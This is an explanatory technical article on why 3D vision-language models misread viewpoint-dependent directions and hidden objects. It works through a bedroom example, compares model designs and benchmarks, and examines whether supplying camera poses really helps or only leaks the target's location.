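# Why 3D language models misread spatial references, hidden objects and viewpoint-dependent directions

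## What a 3D language model is given and what it is asked

A 3D language model is a large language model that takes a three-dimensional scene, usually one scanned room, and text as input. It answers questions about the room, describes objects in it, or picks out the object that a phrase describes. The first ones date from 2023, and their developers intend them for household robots and augmented reality. *An overview of 3D Vision-Language Models* (Lobo, Matias and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from embedding models, which compare a 3D shape with a picture or a sentence and return a similarity score but no text.

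3D language models often make mistakes when a room holds several objects of the same kind, when something stands in front of the object in question, or when the answer depends on where the person asking is standing. Models that get only pictures or video make these mistakes too, but a picture doesn't show what is behind a wardrobe. A 3D language model gets the geometry of the room, so its confusion of left with right needs another explanation. The first place to look is the model's input, which varies a good deal between designs.

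### One room, two observers

In this example, a small bedroom has a bed at (2,2) and a lamp on either side of it, at (1,2) and (3,2), with positions in metres on the floor plan. A tall wardrobe, 0.6 m wide, stands at (2.5,1). Observer A at (2,0) and Observer B at (2,4) face the bed from opposite sides.

```
y=4                B   (facing down the page)
y=3
y=2     lamp      bed       lamp
y=1                 wardrobe
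y=0                A   (facing up the page)
        x=1       x=2       x=3
```

"The lamp to the right of the bed" is a referring expression, a phrase meant to single out one object. The lamp it refers to is the target, the bed is the anchor, and the other lamp is a distractor. The target is the lamp at (3,2) for A and the lamp at (1,2) for B.

An observer with heading (a,b) has the right-hand direction (b,−a). A's heading is (0,1), so A's right is (1,0); B's heading is (0,−1), so B's right is (−1,0). The step from the bed to the lamp at (3,2) is (1,0). Its dot product with the right-hand direction is +1 for A and −1 for B, so the lamp is right of the bed for A and left of it for B. "Right of" is therefore a view-dependent relation. "The lamp nearer the wardrobe" refers to the same lamp for every observer, because the lamp at (3,2) is about 1.1 metres from the wardrobe and the other is about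 1.8.

Directions need a frame of reference, and people often switch between frames without saying so. The observer's frame (also called egocentric) measures from the viewer's position and heading, as above. An object-centred frame measures from the front of some other person or thing. Suppose the bed's headboard is at the end away from A. Someone sitting up against it looks towards A and has the lamp at (1,2) on their right, so "the right side of the bed" in the bed's frame is the opposite side from the one A means. The world frame is the set of axes in which the scan stores its coordinates, and in that frame the target is "the lamp at x = 3".

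*Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides frames more coarsely, into an intrinsic frame that belongs to an object and an extrinsic frame that includes the rest of the scene. This division does not separate a moving observer from the fixed axes of the room, and A and B depend entirely on that distinction.

World coordinates are arbitrary. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-3D* that images have a standard pixel grid while 3D scenes have no universal reference frame, so the same object can have entirely different coordinates in another scan. A model therefore cannot learn that a larger x always means "further right". It has to work out left and right each time from a position and a heading, if these are supplied.

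### Three ways to turn a room into tokens

To make a scan, a person walks through a room with a camera that records colour and depth. Each frame comes with a camera pose, the camera's position and orientation when it took the frame. Software follows a ray through each pixel to the measured depth, then uses the pose to convert the end point into room coordinates. Together, the end points form a point cloud, a set of coloured points with x, y and z coordinates. Most of the work described here uses ScanNet, a collection of such recordings with 1,201 indoor scans for training and 312 for validation.

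A language model works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens. A room has far more points than the model can process, so some information has to be left out.

**One or a few tokens per object.** *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (Huang, Yong and colleagues, 2023) introduces LEO, a model that first cuts the point cloud into objects with a segmentation network, Mask3D. It then samples 1,024 points from each object, and a frozen encoder condenses them into one vector. The next module adds position by computing five numbers for every pair of objects: the distance between their centres, and the sine and cosine of the horizontal and vertical angles of the line that joins them. These numbers rescale the attention between the two objects, which is how much one object's vector draws on the other's.

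In the bedroom, with angles measured from the x axis, the lamp at (3,2) is 1 metre from the bed at 0 degrees, and the lamp at (1,2) is 1 metre from it at 180 degrees. These values are the same for A and B. For tasks that depend on the agent's own position, LEO adds a token that acts as an extra object and includes the agent's location and heading. The input for those tasks therefore contains everything needed to determine which direction is "right", but the design alone doesn't show whether the trained model combines this information correctly.

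*Chat-Scene* (2023) also starts from Mask3D but gives each object three tokens: an identifier, a shape vector from a 3D encoder, and an appearance vector that averages image features over many views. Its main description includes no separate code for position, so an object's position could reach the language model only through the point coordinates in the shape encoder and whatever the images happen to show. The identifiers let a user say "object 23" instead of "the rightmost bin", which *Chat-Scene* presents as a way to avoid the ambiguity of viewpoint-dependent words. This helps only if the user already knows the object's number. Otherwise, the model must still resolve phrases such as "the lamp to the right of the bed".

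In *Chat-Scene++*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same group's successor model and acknowledge that the older one treated objects in isolation. The new model takes its 3D vectors from an encoder that processes the whole scene, so an object's vector can include information about its surroundings. It also handles occlusion, where something in between hides an object, when it collects appearance features, by checking the depth image and leaving out any point the camera could not see in that frame. It then averages the features over all frames. The lamp at (3,2) would get a good vector from the frames that show it, but the average contains no separate record of the places from which the wardrobe hides it.

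**Tokens for the whole scene.** Other designs don't use a list of objects. *LL3DA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) samples 40,000 points and compresses the encoded scene into 32 vectors, whose content depends on the instruction and on any click or box from the user. This is severe compression for a furnished room, and no vector is assigned to a particular object.

LL3DA writes explicit locations as text, using whole numbers from 0 to 255 scaled to the bounds of the scan. If the bedroom is 4 metres wide, the lamps, which are 2 metres apart, get x values of about 64 and 191, a gap of 127 steps. In a room twice as wide, the same 2 metres would be only about 64 steps. The conversion preserves order along each axis, but the numbers alone do not give a distance in metres.

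*3D-LLaVA* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2025) groups neighbouring points into patches called superpoints, hundreds or a few thousand to a room. It lets the superpoints exchange information and passes on only the 100 that score highest for belonging to an object. During this exchange, a penalty proportional to distance weakens the attention between superpoints far apart. The penalty doesn't distinguish left from right, and it is the same for both lamps because each is 1 metre from the bed. Information about direction has to come from the point features.

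Deng and colleagues also varied the number of superpoints. Increasing it from 50 to 100 raised a question-answering score from 91.1 to 92.6, and at 400 the score was 92.3. These results justify using 100 on this benchmark, but they are little evidence of how well 100 works for an object like a small lamp behind a wardrobe, whose patches may be left out.

**Images with 3D position codes.** The remaining approach gives the model images along with the 3D position of each part of the image. Zheng, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Video-3D LLM*, divide selected video frames into small patches, average the room coordinates of the pixels in each patch, turn the average into a vector of sines and cosines, and add that vector to the patch's image features. They keep the input similar to ordinary images because models have been trained on enormous numbers of images and very few scanned rooms.

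Memory limits the number of frames a model can be given. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a method that repeatedly picks the frame showing the most space not yet covered, and they warn that leaving anything out may do irreversible damage. The code attached to a patch gives the position of the visible surface but not the position of the camera, and the camera that made the scan is not the observer in the question anyway.

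Lin and colleagues' Qwen-3D, from August 2026, merges image features that fall in the same 5-centimetre cube and encodes x, y and z by rotating the vectors that the attention layers compare. This makes the attention between two tokens sensitive to the displacement between them along the axes of the scan. LEO, Chat-Scene and Video-3D LLM all rely on a separate detector to propose objects, and Lin and colleagues object that a model which selects from proposals can never locate an object missing from them. Qwen-3D instead has a decoder that marks the target directly among the scene's tokens.

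| Model | What stands for the room | How position enters | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | one token per object | distances and angles between objects; a token for the agent's place and heading | objects the segmenter misses; fine shape |
| Chat-Scene | three tokens per object | no separate code | missed objects; layout around each object |
| LL3DA | 32 vectors | point coordinates in the encoder; numbers from 0 to 255 in text | individual objects; distances in metres |
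| 3D-LLaVA | 100 superpoints | point features; distances between superpoints | patches that score low as objects |
| Video-3D LLM | patches of selected frames | room coordinates added to each patch | whatever the selected frames miss |
| Qwen-3D | one token per occupied 5 cm cube | rotation by x, y and z | differences between views of one spot |

The best design is hard to identify because the models also differ in their language models and training data. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) compares two of the layouts, video patches and sampled points, more fairly by using one backbone for both. It argues that averaging within cubes blurs what different views show, while ordinary point sampling keeps an arbitrary view of each spot. It therefore spreads the sample over both the points and the camera positions from which they were seen. With this sampling, both layouts averaged 101.1 over ten training runs,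 on a scale where the released Video-3D LLM scores 100. The comparison left out object tokens, and the scale combines several general benchmarks, so it could easily hide a weakness confined to view-dependent phrases.

### The tasks and their scores

The standard tasks are older than 3D language models. They date from 2019 to 2022, when researchers trained a separate network for each task. Current models and tests still build on them, and Chat-Scene++ reports its 2026 results on the same datasets.

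Locating an object from a phrase goes back to *ScanRefer* (Chen, Chang and Nießner, 2019), which collected 51,583 descriptions of 11,046 objects in 800 ScanNet scenes. Each annotator saw the room from a random viewpoint that included the target, could move the camera freely, and wrote at least two sentences. Other workers then tried to find the object from the description, and the authors discarded 2,823 descriptions that failed this test. Spatial language appears in 98.7% of the descriptions. In one example, the nightstand "is on the right of the bed". Most such datasets give the model phrases like this without the camera pose.

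The score is based on IoU (intersection over union), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the volume they cover together. Acc@0.5 is the share of predictions with an IoU above 0.5, and Acc@0.25 lowers the threshold to 0.25. If a lamp fills a 30-centimetre cube, a box of the right size placed 10 centimetres too far to one side has an IoU of exactly 0.5 and fails Acc@0.5. A perfect box around the wrong lamp has an IoU of 0 and also fails, so the score doesn't show whether the model misplaced the box or misunderstood the phrase. The same problem affects mIoU, the average overlap, which Deng and colleagues report for 3D-LLaVA (43.3% on ScanRefer). A model that always finds the right object but outlines it badly can have the same mIoU as one that outlines objects accurately but picks the wrong one half the time.

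As a partial remedy, Chen, Chang and Nießner report separately on "unique" cases, where the target is the only object of its class in the scene, and "multiple" cases, which make up about four in five of the validation set. Even with the true boxes supplied, so that box quality hardly mattered, their network chose correctly in only 32% of the multiple cases, compared with 18% for a random pick among boxes of the right class. The full system, which finds its own boxes, reached 27.4% over all cases at the 0.5 threshold. Chat-Scene later reached 50.2%, and the video version of *Pts3D-LLM* reached 53.5%.

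*ReferIt3D* (Achlioptas, Abdelreheem and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of similar objects. In its two datasets, every scene contains several objects of the target's class, and the model is given their boxes, so it only has to choose one. Sr3D has 83,500 phrases generated from templates, and Nr3D has 41,503 freely worded phrases covering 76 object classes. The datasets also separate phrases that require knowing which way an anchor faces from those that do not, such as "the lamp closer to the white armchair". This makes them more useful than ScanRefer for diagnosing errors.

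ScanQA contains ordinary questions about a room, such as where something is or what colour it has. Answers are usually scored with CIDEr, which measures the word sequences they share with human answers and gives rare sequences more weight. A model that answers "on the left side of the bed" therefore gets partial credit when the correct answer is "on the right side of the bed", because the two phrases share most of their words. Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, avoids this problem, and a refined version allows small differences in wording.

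Published scores can also depend on what the model was given. In one comparison, LEO has a CIDEr of 101.4 on ScanQA, well above 3D-LLaVA's 92.6, but Deng and colleagues note that LEO had access to the true object the question was about. *Chat-Scene* lists LEO's score as 80.0.

SQA3D comes closest to the problem of observers A and B. Each item describes in words where the agent is and what it faces, followed by a question to be answered from that position. In an example from *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the agent faces a trash can with a table behind it and asks what is on its right; the answer is a whiteboard. The description replaces a camera pose, but some descriptions specify the viewpoint more precisely than others. "I am facing the bed" fits both A and B, but adding "and the wardrobe is in front of me, slightly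 to the right" makes it fit only A.

Accuracy on SQA3D has risen from about 30% to over 50% in recent years, and Pts3D-LLM reaches nearly 60%. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the 3D input. When Chat-Scene was given only appearance features from a single image of each object, its Acc@0.5 on ScanRefer was 32.9%, against 50.2% for the full model. On SQA3D, the same two versions scored 53.2% and 54.6%. Because removing the 3D features barely lowers the SQA3D score, the benchmark is a poor measure of 3D understanding. This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that models can score well on it using text alone.

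### Hidden, half-seen and never scanned

A, at (2,0), asks for the lamp to the right of the bed, which is the one at (3,2). The wardrobe covers x from 2.2 to 2.8 at y = 1, so from A's position it hides everything between x = 2.4 and x = 3.6 on the line through the bed and the lamps. That includes the lamp A asked for, so A sees only the other one. B can see both lamps because, from B's position, the wardrobe is behind them.

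A cannot see this lamp, but it is in the scan. An image-based model given only A's view can choose only the one visible lamp. A 3D language model given the full point cloud has both lamps to choose from, and the correct answer is the hidden one, (3,2). If A asks how many lamps are visible from here, the correct answer is one, and the model must work out what blocks A's line of sight to get it.

If the bed is wider than 0.8 metres, it is only partly visible from A because the wardrobe hides some of its right side. A scan can also miss part of an object. When the camera passes an object on one side only, the point cloud contains only the surface on that side. Benchmarks underrepresent this case. For ScanRefer, Chen, Chang and Nießner removed objects whose reconstructions were too incomplete to recognise, and showed their annotators photographs to make up for gaps in the rest. A good ScanRefer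 score is therefore little evidence that a model can handle badly scanned objects.

Suppose the person scanning the room never left A's position. The scan would contain no points from the lamp at (3,2), and the right answer would be that the scan does not show what is there. That answer is hard to reach because a point cloud records only surfaces, so empty air that the camera looked through and a corner that it never saw both appear as space without points. The original depth images and camera poses could be used to distinguish the two, but the designs above that pass on only objects or points have dropped that information.

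Some models can report that they found no match. 3D-LLaVA was trained on Multi3DRefer, a dataset in which a phrase may match several objects or none, and it can reply "Sorry, I cannot find this object." It gives the same reply whether the room has no such lamp, the camera never captured the lamp, or the lamp's patches were not among the 100 kept.

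## Stating the viewpoint, so that left and right have an answer

"The lamp to the right of the bed" is the lamp at (3,2) for A and the lamp at (1,2) for B. A model that is given the phrase and the scan, but not where the speaker stands, has no basis for choosing between them. Its wrong answers are then weak evidence about how well it understands space, so a diagnosis has to start by checking that the question had an answer.

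### The heading decides the side

The dot product that placed the lamp for A and B works for any heading f = (fx, fy) of length 1. With r = (fy, −fx) as the observer's right, call the result s:

s = (target − anchor) · r

A positive s means right, a negative s means left, and zero means neither. In the bedroom, s equals fy for the lamp at (3,2) and −fy for the lamp at (1,2).

| Observer | Heading | s, lamp at (3,2) | s, lamp at (1,2) |
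|---|---|---|---|
| A at (2,0) | (0,1) | +1 | −1 |
| B at (2,4) | (0,−1) | −1 | +1 |
| someone at (0,2) | (1,0) | 0 | 0 |

The lamp at (3,2) is on the right for the half of all headings with a positive fy, and on the left for nearly all the rest. Without the heading, choosing between the lamps is a 50/50 guess. For the person at (0,2), who looks along the row, one lamp is in front of the bed and the other is behind it.

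The observer's position does not appear in the formula. If A steps sideways to (3.5,0) and keeps the same heading, the lamp at (3,2) is still to the right of the bed, although both lamps are now on A's own left. Position matters when the observer is the anchor ("the lamp on my right") and when something blocks the view. "Right of the bed" requires only an approximate heading. If A turns by 30 degrees, s for the lamp at (3,2) only falls from 1 to 0.87.

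In a picture, "left" means left from the camera's viewpoint. A point cloud merged from many frames has no such default, because nothing in it identifies any one camera pose as the speaker's.

### Training data without observers

Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-aware 3D Large Multimodal Models*, call questions about left and right ill-posed when no viewpoint is given, because the input does not determine the answer. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, judge whether items in the common datasets require a lateral direction such as "left" or "behind". Between 40% and 95% did, depending on the dataset. Their supplement gives 46.7% for ScanQA, 89.7% for Scan2Cap (a dataset of object descriptions) and 95.2% for SQA3D. None of the datasets supplies a camera pose with its questions.

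These percentages overstate how many items lack an answer. GPT-OSS-20B was instructed to treat "against" as a direction word, so a desk "up against wall" is counted as needing a direction, even though it is against the wall for every observer. The model was also instructed to group beds with symmetrical objects such as dishes, although a headboard gives a bed a front. SQA3D describes the observer in words, which often narrows the viewpoint. A phrase can also contain "left" without depending on it, as in "the brown chair left of the door" in a room with one brown chair.

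Shi, Wu and Lee (2024) found in *Viewpoint-Aware Visual Grounding in 3D Scenes* that "left" and "right" make up 56% of the spatial words in ScanRefer, and "front" and "behind" another 20%. In Nr3D the shares are 36% and 19%. In the template-generated Sr3D they are only 9% and 3%, because "closest" and "farthest" dominate. A good score on Sr3D is therefore weak evidence that a model understands "left" and "right".

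Leaving speakers' poses out of the training data also affects what a model learns. Suppose half of the training phrases about rooms like this one come from A's side and half from B's. "The lamp to the right of the bed" then refers to the lamp at (3,2) half of the time. With no clue to the speaker's side, the model minimises its training loss by giving each lamp a probability of one half, as it would if the word "right" were missing. If 80% of the phrases came from A's side, the model would learn where annotators tend to stand, so it would prefer A's lamp and usually be wrong for B. Even a model with an adequate design could therefore fail to learn to use "left" and "right" from this data.

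### Finding a pose and turning the room to it

Liu and colleagues try to repair the existing datasets. Their procedure, PoseRecover, looks for a suitable pose among those of the ScanNet video from which the scan was made. It keeps one frame in 25 and computes, for every remaining pose and every object, how much of the object the camera saw:

1. It converts each point p of the scan into camera coordinates, p′ = R⁻¹(p − t), where t is the camera's position and R its rotation.
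2. It projects p′ onto the image to find the pixel where the point would appear. Points outside the frustum, the pyramid of space that the camera covers, drop out.
3. For each pixel it keeps the smallest depth in a table called a depth buffer. A point at a greater depth is behind something and doesn't count as visible.
4. The score of the pose for an object is the share of the object's points that are visible.

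When a dataset gives only a bounding box, PoseRecover estimates the share of the box inside the frustum. It then picks a pose that shows the object annotated for the question. One variant picks the pose with the highest score. The default discards the top and bottom 30% of the poses that show the object and picks one of the rest at random.

PoseRecover never uses the words of the question to choose the pose. In the bedroom example, the wardrobe hides the lamp at (3,2) from A, so A's pose scores zero for the lamp that A asked about. PoseRecover would instead choose a pose that shows the lamp, perhaps B's, from which the lamp is to the *left* of the bed. The training example would then pair A's phrase with a pose that makes it false. Without the wardrobe, A's and B's poses would score about the same, and the choice would be arbitrary. Discarding the extremes makes the candidate poses more alike,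 but it can't make them match the speaker's viewpoint. It also hardly changes 3D-LLaVA's ScanRefer score, which stays between 54.8% and 55.4% however much Liu and colleagues discard.

The next step, PoseAlign, gives the pose to the model. The most successful version moves and rotates the whole point cloud so that the camera is at the origin, with the first axis pointing forward and the second to the left. In the bedroom this gives the following floor coordinates:

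| Object | In the scan | From A (forward, left) | From B (forward, left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| first lamp | (3, 2) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| second lamp | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| wardrobe | (2.5, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (3, 0.5) |

"Right of the bed" now means "a smaller second coordinate than the bed's" in every room and for every observer, so a model can learn it as a rule. Two alternatives leave the points' coordinates unchanged. One adds features computed from the pose to the object or scene tokens, and the other writes the camera's position and axes into the prompt as numbers.

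Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 3D-LLaVA with each version. They kept the point-cloud encoder frozen and trained only the projection layer and a small set of weights added to the language model. "Judged accuracy" below is the share of answers that a grading language model accepts. All figures are percentages.

| Pose given to 3D-LLaVA | ScanRefer mIoU | Multi3DRefer mIoU | ScanQA judged accuracy | Scan2Cap judged accuracy |
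|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.6 | 48.1 | 45.7 | 28.1 |
| random pose, scene turned | 39.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 | 25.8 |
| sampled pose that shows the target, scene turned | 55.4 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 31.4 |
| pose that best shows the target, scene turned | 68.5 | 60.2 | 47.5 | 29.7 |
| the same best pose, as text | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 28.1 |
| the same best pose, as added features | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 23.5 |

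The default version raises ScanRefer mIoU by 12.8 points, which the abstract reports as a 30% improvement. Gains on the other models are much smaller. Chat-Scene, which received the pose as added features, rose from 46.4% to 46.9% on ScanRefer's Acc@0.5, and LL3DA rose from 34.7% to 35.6% on ScanQA's judged accuracy.

### An explanation of the phrase, or a pointer to the target

Liu and colleagues conclude that the missing pose limited the performance of 3D language models. But PoseRecover uses the annotated target to choose the pose, so the pose also carries information about where the target is.

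Suppose the chosen camera is at (3,3.5), looking down the page. The lamp at (3,2) is straight ahead, 1.5 metres away, and the other lamp is 53 degrees off to the side. A model that picks the lamp nearest the middle of the view answers the item correctly without using the word "right". It does so even when the word is false, as it is here, because the lamp at (3,2) is to the left of the bed from this camera.

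The table suggests that this happens. Replacing a sampled pose with the one that best shows the target adds 13.1 points on ScanRefer. The best view of a lamp is no more likely than another view to be from the speaker's side, so it probably doesn't make "left" and "right" clearer, but it does show the lamp clearly, usually near the middle. On ScanQA, where the answer is a few words, the same change adds only 0.2 points. On Scan2Cap, where the model already knows which object to describe, judged accuracy falls by 1.7 points.

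To test robustness, Liu and colleagues also added random errors to the best pose. With errors of up to 15 degrees and 0.2 metres, ScanRefer mIoU fell from 68.5% to 62.5%, and with errors of up to 30 degrees and 0.5 metres it fell to 53.2%. Turning the observer by 30 degrees or less seldom swaps left and right, yet the larger errors removed more than half of the gain. This loss would be expected if the pose acted as a pointer to the target.

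ScanQA allows another check, because Liu and colleagues report results separately for questions that need a direction and those that don't. If the pose helps by making clear which way is left and which is right, only the questions that need a direction should improve.

| 3D-LLaVA on ScanQA | CIDEr, no pose | CIDEr, with pose | Judged accuracy, no pose | Judged accuracy, with pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
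| questions that need a direction | 91.6 | 96.1 (+4.5) | 37.8 | 40.3 (+2.5) |
| questions that do not | 97.6 | 101.8 (+4.2) | 52.4 | 53.3 (+0.9) |

CIDEr improves by almost the same amount for direction questions as for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that some direction questions ended up in the wrong group, but a great many would have to be misplaced to explain gains this close. Judged accuracy fits their account better, and it is the better measure here because CIDEr gives partial credit even when the side is wrong. Even so, the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 14.6 points to 13.0. Either the recovered poses are often wrong, or most of the difficulty of direction questions comes from something else. On Scan2Cap, judged accuracy rises by 3.3 points where a direction is needed and by 3.0 where it isn't.

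In their supplement, Liu and colleagues respond to the objection about leaked information. They point out that the pose is part of the task as they define it, which is fair but doesn't explain the gain. They also sample the pose instead of always using the best view. This removes the most precise clue to the target's location, but every sampled pose still shows at least part of the target.

They also froze the encoder, which is a more substantial control. When they gave the original 3D-LLaVA turned scenes without retraining it, its ScanRefer score fell to 37.5%, so the frozen parts did not already favor whatever is straight ahead. But the language model's added weights could still learn to favor it, and the language model produces the vector that determines which points 3D-LLaVA marks.

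Finally, they trained a model on PoseRecover's poses and tested it with random ones. It scored 42.9%, against 42.6% for the original, and they argue that a model relying on a shortcut would have scored below the original. The test shows that the model can still find objects without help from the pose. But a random pose removes both the pointer and the correct frame of reference, so losing either one could explain why nearly all of the gain disappeared.

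Adding poses did not improve results on SQA3D, the benchmark that should benefit most from them. SQA3D has no object annotations for PoseRecover to use, so Liu and colleagues supplied random poses, and 3D-LLaVA's judged accuracy fell from 57.9% to 57.4%.

### Choosing the pose without the answer

A robot that maps a room as it moves knows where its camera has been, so Liu and colleagues treat the pose as already available in practice. The robot still has to decide which of its past poses fits the question, without an annotated target. Liu and colleagues propose searching a map of the room for the object named in the question, then choosing a pose that shows it. In the bedroom, a search for "lamp" returns two lamps. *RGB-Pointmap Pretraining for Unified 3D Scene Understanding* (2026) presents a model that compares the whole phrase with every view of the scene and picks the best match. The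 model picks views better than earlier encoders on ScanRefer, Nr3D and Sr3D. But a view that shows the right lamp well may not be the speaker's view, and finding such a view already requires working out which lamp the phrase means.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tried to predict the speaker's viewpoint with VPP-Net, a specialised network that has no large language model. They placed virtual observers in ScanNet rooms, on a 10 × 10 grid of positions and at headings 10 degrees apart, and generated phrases that were true for each observer. VPP-Net learned from 36,117 of these examples to predict a position and heading from the phrase and the scene. It then moves the scene to that viewpoint and looks for the target.

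VPP-Net's results show the pattern that was missing from ScanQA. Accuracy on the Nr3D phrases that depend on the viewpoint rose from 46.0% for the network it builds on to 52.4%, while accuracy on the other phrases rose only from 58.0% to 58.6%. VPP-Net also differs from its predecessor in other ways, including an extra training objective for recognising the same object from different sides, so the predicted viewpoint may not account for the whole gain. But VPP-Net predicted the viewpoint without access to the target, and the gain is mostly on phrases where a viewpoint should matter. The result also means that phrases and rooms often contain some clue to where the speaker stood, so "ill-posed" is a matter of degree.

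Chen and colleagues recorded the annotators' viewpoints for ScanRefer and released them in January 2023, with the camera's position, rotation and the point it was aimed at. ScanRefer is therefore an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that annotators' poses in crowdsourced datasets can never be accurately recovered. Video frames are a poor substitute for the recorded viewpoints. In *Supplementary Material for Scan2Cap*, Chen, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tried to match the viewpoints to frames of the ScanNet videos, which PoseRecover also uses, and found that an exact match was often impossible. Captions written from the matched frames had a CIDEr of 11.5, compared with 49.6 for images rendered from the annotators' viewpoints. They attribute the difference partly to blur and the narrow field of view, so it isn't due to wrong poses alone.

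The recorded poses would allow a cleaner experiment. An annotator's camera usually points towards the target, so its position and heading together hint at where the target is, but "right of the bed" depends only on the heading. Rotating each scene around the centre of the room to match the annotator's heading, without moving the origin to the camera, would determine which way is left and right while revealing much less about the target's location.

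### When only the relation identifies the target

*3D Segmentation Using Viewpoint-Dependent Spatial Relationships* (Nanri, Reichard and colleagues, 2026) avoids uncertain poses by starting from the pose and generating a phrase to fit it. The dataset, from May 2026, takes camera poses from ScanNet, lists the objects visible from each, and tests every pair of objects against geometric rules. The phrases have the form "the object that is to the right of the highlighted bed". They don't include the target's colour, shape or even category. A mask marks the anchor object, in this case the bed, so the model doesn't have to find it first.

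The rules use the edges of the objects' bounding boxes, measured along the camera's axes:

- An object is right of the anchor if its left edge is further right than the anchor's right edge, and the gaps between the boxes in height and in depth are both under 0.5 metres.
- It is behind the anchor if its nearest edge is further away than the anchor's furthest edge, and the gaps sideways and in height are under 0.5 metres.
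- "Left" and "in front" mirror these rules. "Above" and "under" use the direction of gravity in place of the camera's axes.

This rule is stricter than checking the sign of s. Seen from A, the centre of the wardrobe is half a metre to the right of the centre of the bed, so s is +0.5. But if the bed is 1.2 metres wide, its right edge is at x = 2.6 and the wardrobe begins at 2.2. The two overlap, so the wardrobe would not count as "right of the bed" in the dataset. The stricter rule leaves out cases that people might disagree about.

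The dataset has 220,841 samples with ten viewpoints per scan and about 10.8 million with 500. In the smaller set, 31,414 samples (14%) use only "above" or "under", which don't depend on where the observer stands, although Nanri and colleagues describe the viewpoint as strictly necessary throughout. The dataset leaves out objects hidden from the chosen pose, so it could include B's request for a lamp but not A's.

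Nanri and colleagues compared several versions of 3D-LLaVA. They give mIoU as a fraction, so 0.30 corresponds to 30% in the tables above.

| 3D-LLaVA | mIoU | Share with IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| not fine-tuned, no pose | 0.07 | 5.5% |
| fine-tuned, no pose | 0.30 | 26.4% |
| fine-tuned, pose as text | 0.45 | 43.8% |
| fine-tuned, pose as a viewpoint token | 0.47 | 47.6% |
| the same, trained three times as long | 0.51 | 52.9% |

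To make the viewpoint token, a small network converts the 16 numbers of the pose matrix into one vector, which joins the scene and word tokens in the language model's input.

The prompts for the models without fine-tuning gave the relation and the anchor but no pose, so nobody could have answered most of them reliably. Nanri and colleagues take the resulting score of 0.07 as a sign that current models struggle with viewpoint-dependent instructions, but it reflects the missing input and doesn't show whether the model could have used a pose. The unfamiliar task also lowered the score, since fine-tuning without any pose raised it to 0.30. The near-zero scores of another model, LLaVA-3D, are even weaker evidence about viewpoints, because its public release lacked the component that locates objects and it had to write out box coordinates as text.

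The useful comparison is between 0.30 and 0.47, because both models had the same training examples and only one had the pose. This is the best evidence so far that a 3D language model can learn to use a viewpoint when given one. The pose can't identify a single target, as PoseRecover's can, because the same pose is used with many anchors and relations. But every target is in the part of the room visible from the pose, so some of the gain may come from ruling out the rest of the room. Scores for each relation would help separate the two effects, since "above" and "under" should improve only through the narrower search, but the published results pool all the relations.

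The scoring is also lenient, because when several objects fit the phrase, marking any one of them correctly earns full credit. Nanri and colleagues trained on ten viewpoints per scan and tested on 500, but they do not describe keeping any rooms back for testing. The result shows that the model can handle new viewpoints, but perhaps only in rooms it was trained on.

Writing the pose as text worked almost as well as the token in Nanri and colleagues' experiment, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment it added only 1.6 points on ScanRefer. The training data probably explain much of the difference. In Nanri and colleagues' dataset, the correct object changes with the pose, so a model has to use the pose to do well. With PoseRecover, the pose may contradict the phrase, and a model can resolve many phrases without it.

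A system can also do the calculation outside the model. *DSSR-3D* (Nguyen, Tran and Tran, 2026) uses a small language model to split a phrase into target, direction and anchor, and then estimates the anchor's position. For every other part of the scene, it takes the offset from the anchor in the camera's horizontal plane and computes its dot product with the requested direction, which for "right" is the s of the bedroom example. It scales the result and adds it to a score for how well that part matches the target's description. The method needs no further training.

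Their scenes consist of small coloured blobs called Gaussians instead of points, and the method they build on, ReferSplat, is not a 3D language model. Average mIoU on their four synthetic scenes was 42.3%, compared with 35.8% for ReferSplat, and on each of two real scenes it was a little over five points higher than ReferSplat's. Scores remain low even when the pose is supplied and a formula computes the direction, so many of the remaining errors may come from finding the anchor, recognising the target or outlining it.

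## Testing how much can be answered without the scene

Once a question states the viewpoint, "right" has one meaning, but a model may still reach the correct answer without using the room. To find out, researchers take the room away and see how much of the score is left:

1. Fine-tune the model on the benchmark's training questions as usual, with the scene.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on the same questions and answers without the scene. This copy is the blind model.
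3. Compare the two copies' scores on the test questions.
4. Discard the questions that both copies answer correctly, and keep the rest as a test that should need the scene.

The second copy needs its own training. Ma and colleagues, who ran this procedure for an ICLR 2026 paper, also tried removing the scene from a finished model. LEO's refined exact-match score on SQA3D fell from 52.2% to 43.3%, but a blind LEO trained on the text alone reached 50.6%. The finished model had been trained with a scene for every question, so part of its drop came from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

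Prompting a language model without training it on the dataset underestimates the problem even more. From the text of SQA3D alone, GPT-4o-mini answered only 112 of 3,519 questions correctly, probably because it hadn't learned which answers and wordings are common in the dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much such learning raises scores on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms. They split the test questions into five parts, trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the text of four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had a score. Without any video input, the model's average score rose from 24.7 to 42.7.

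### Why a blind model can guess

Ma and colleagues give the example "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?" In an indoor scan, the answer is almost always "TV". If it is "TV" in nine training questions out of ten, a blind model learns to answer "TV" every time and scores 90%. A model with perfect 3D vision can then score at most ten points higher.

Some questions can be answered without the scene even though they contain direction words. One SQA3D question asks "What is to my left that gives me natural light in the room?", and the answer is a window. Another asks which instrument in front of the observer is "ebony and ivory". A model that confuses left with right, or front with back, can still answer both correctly. In the bedroom example, the answer to "What is on the right of the bed that I can switch on to read?" is "lamp" for both A and B, even though they mean different lamps.

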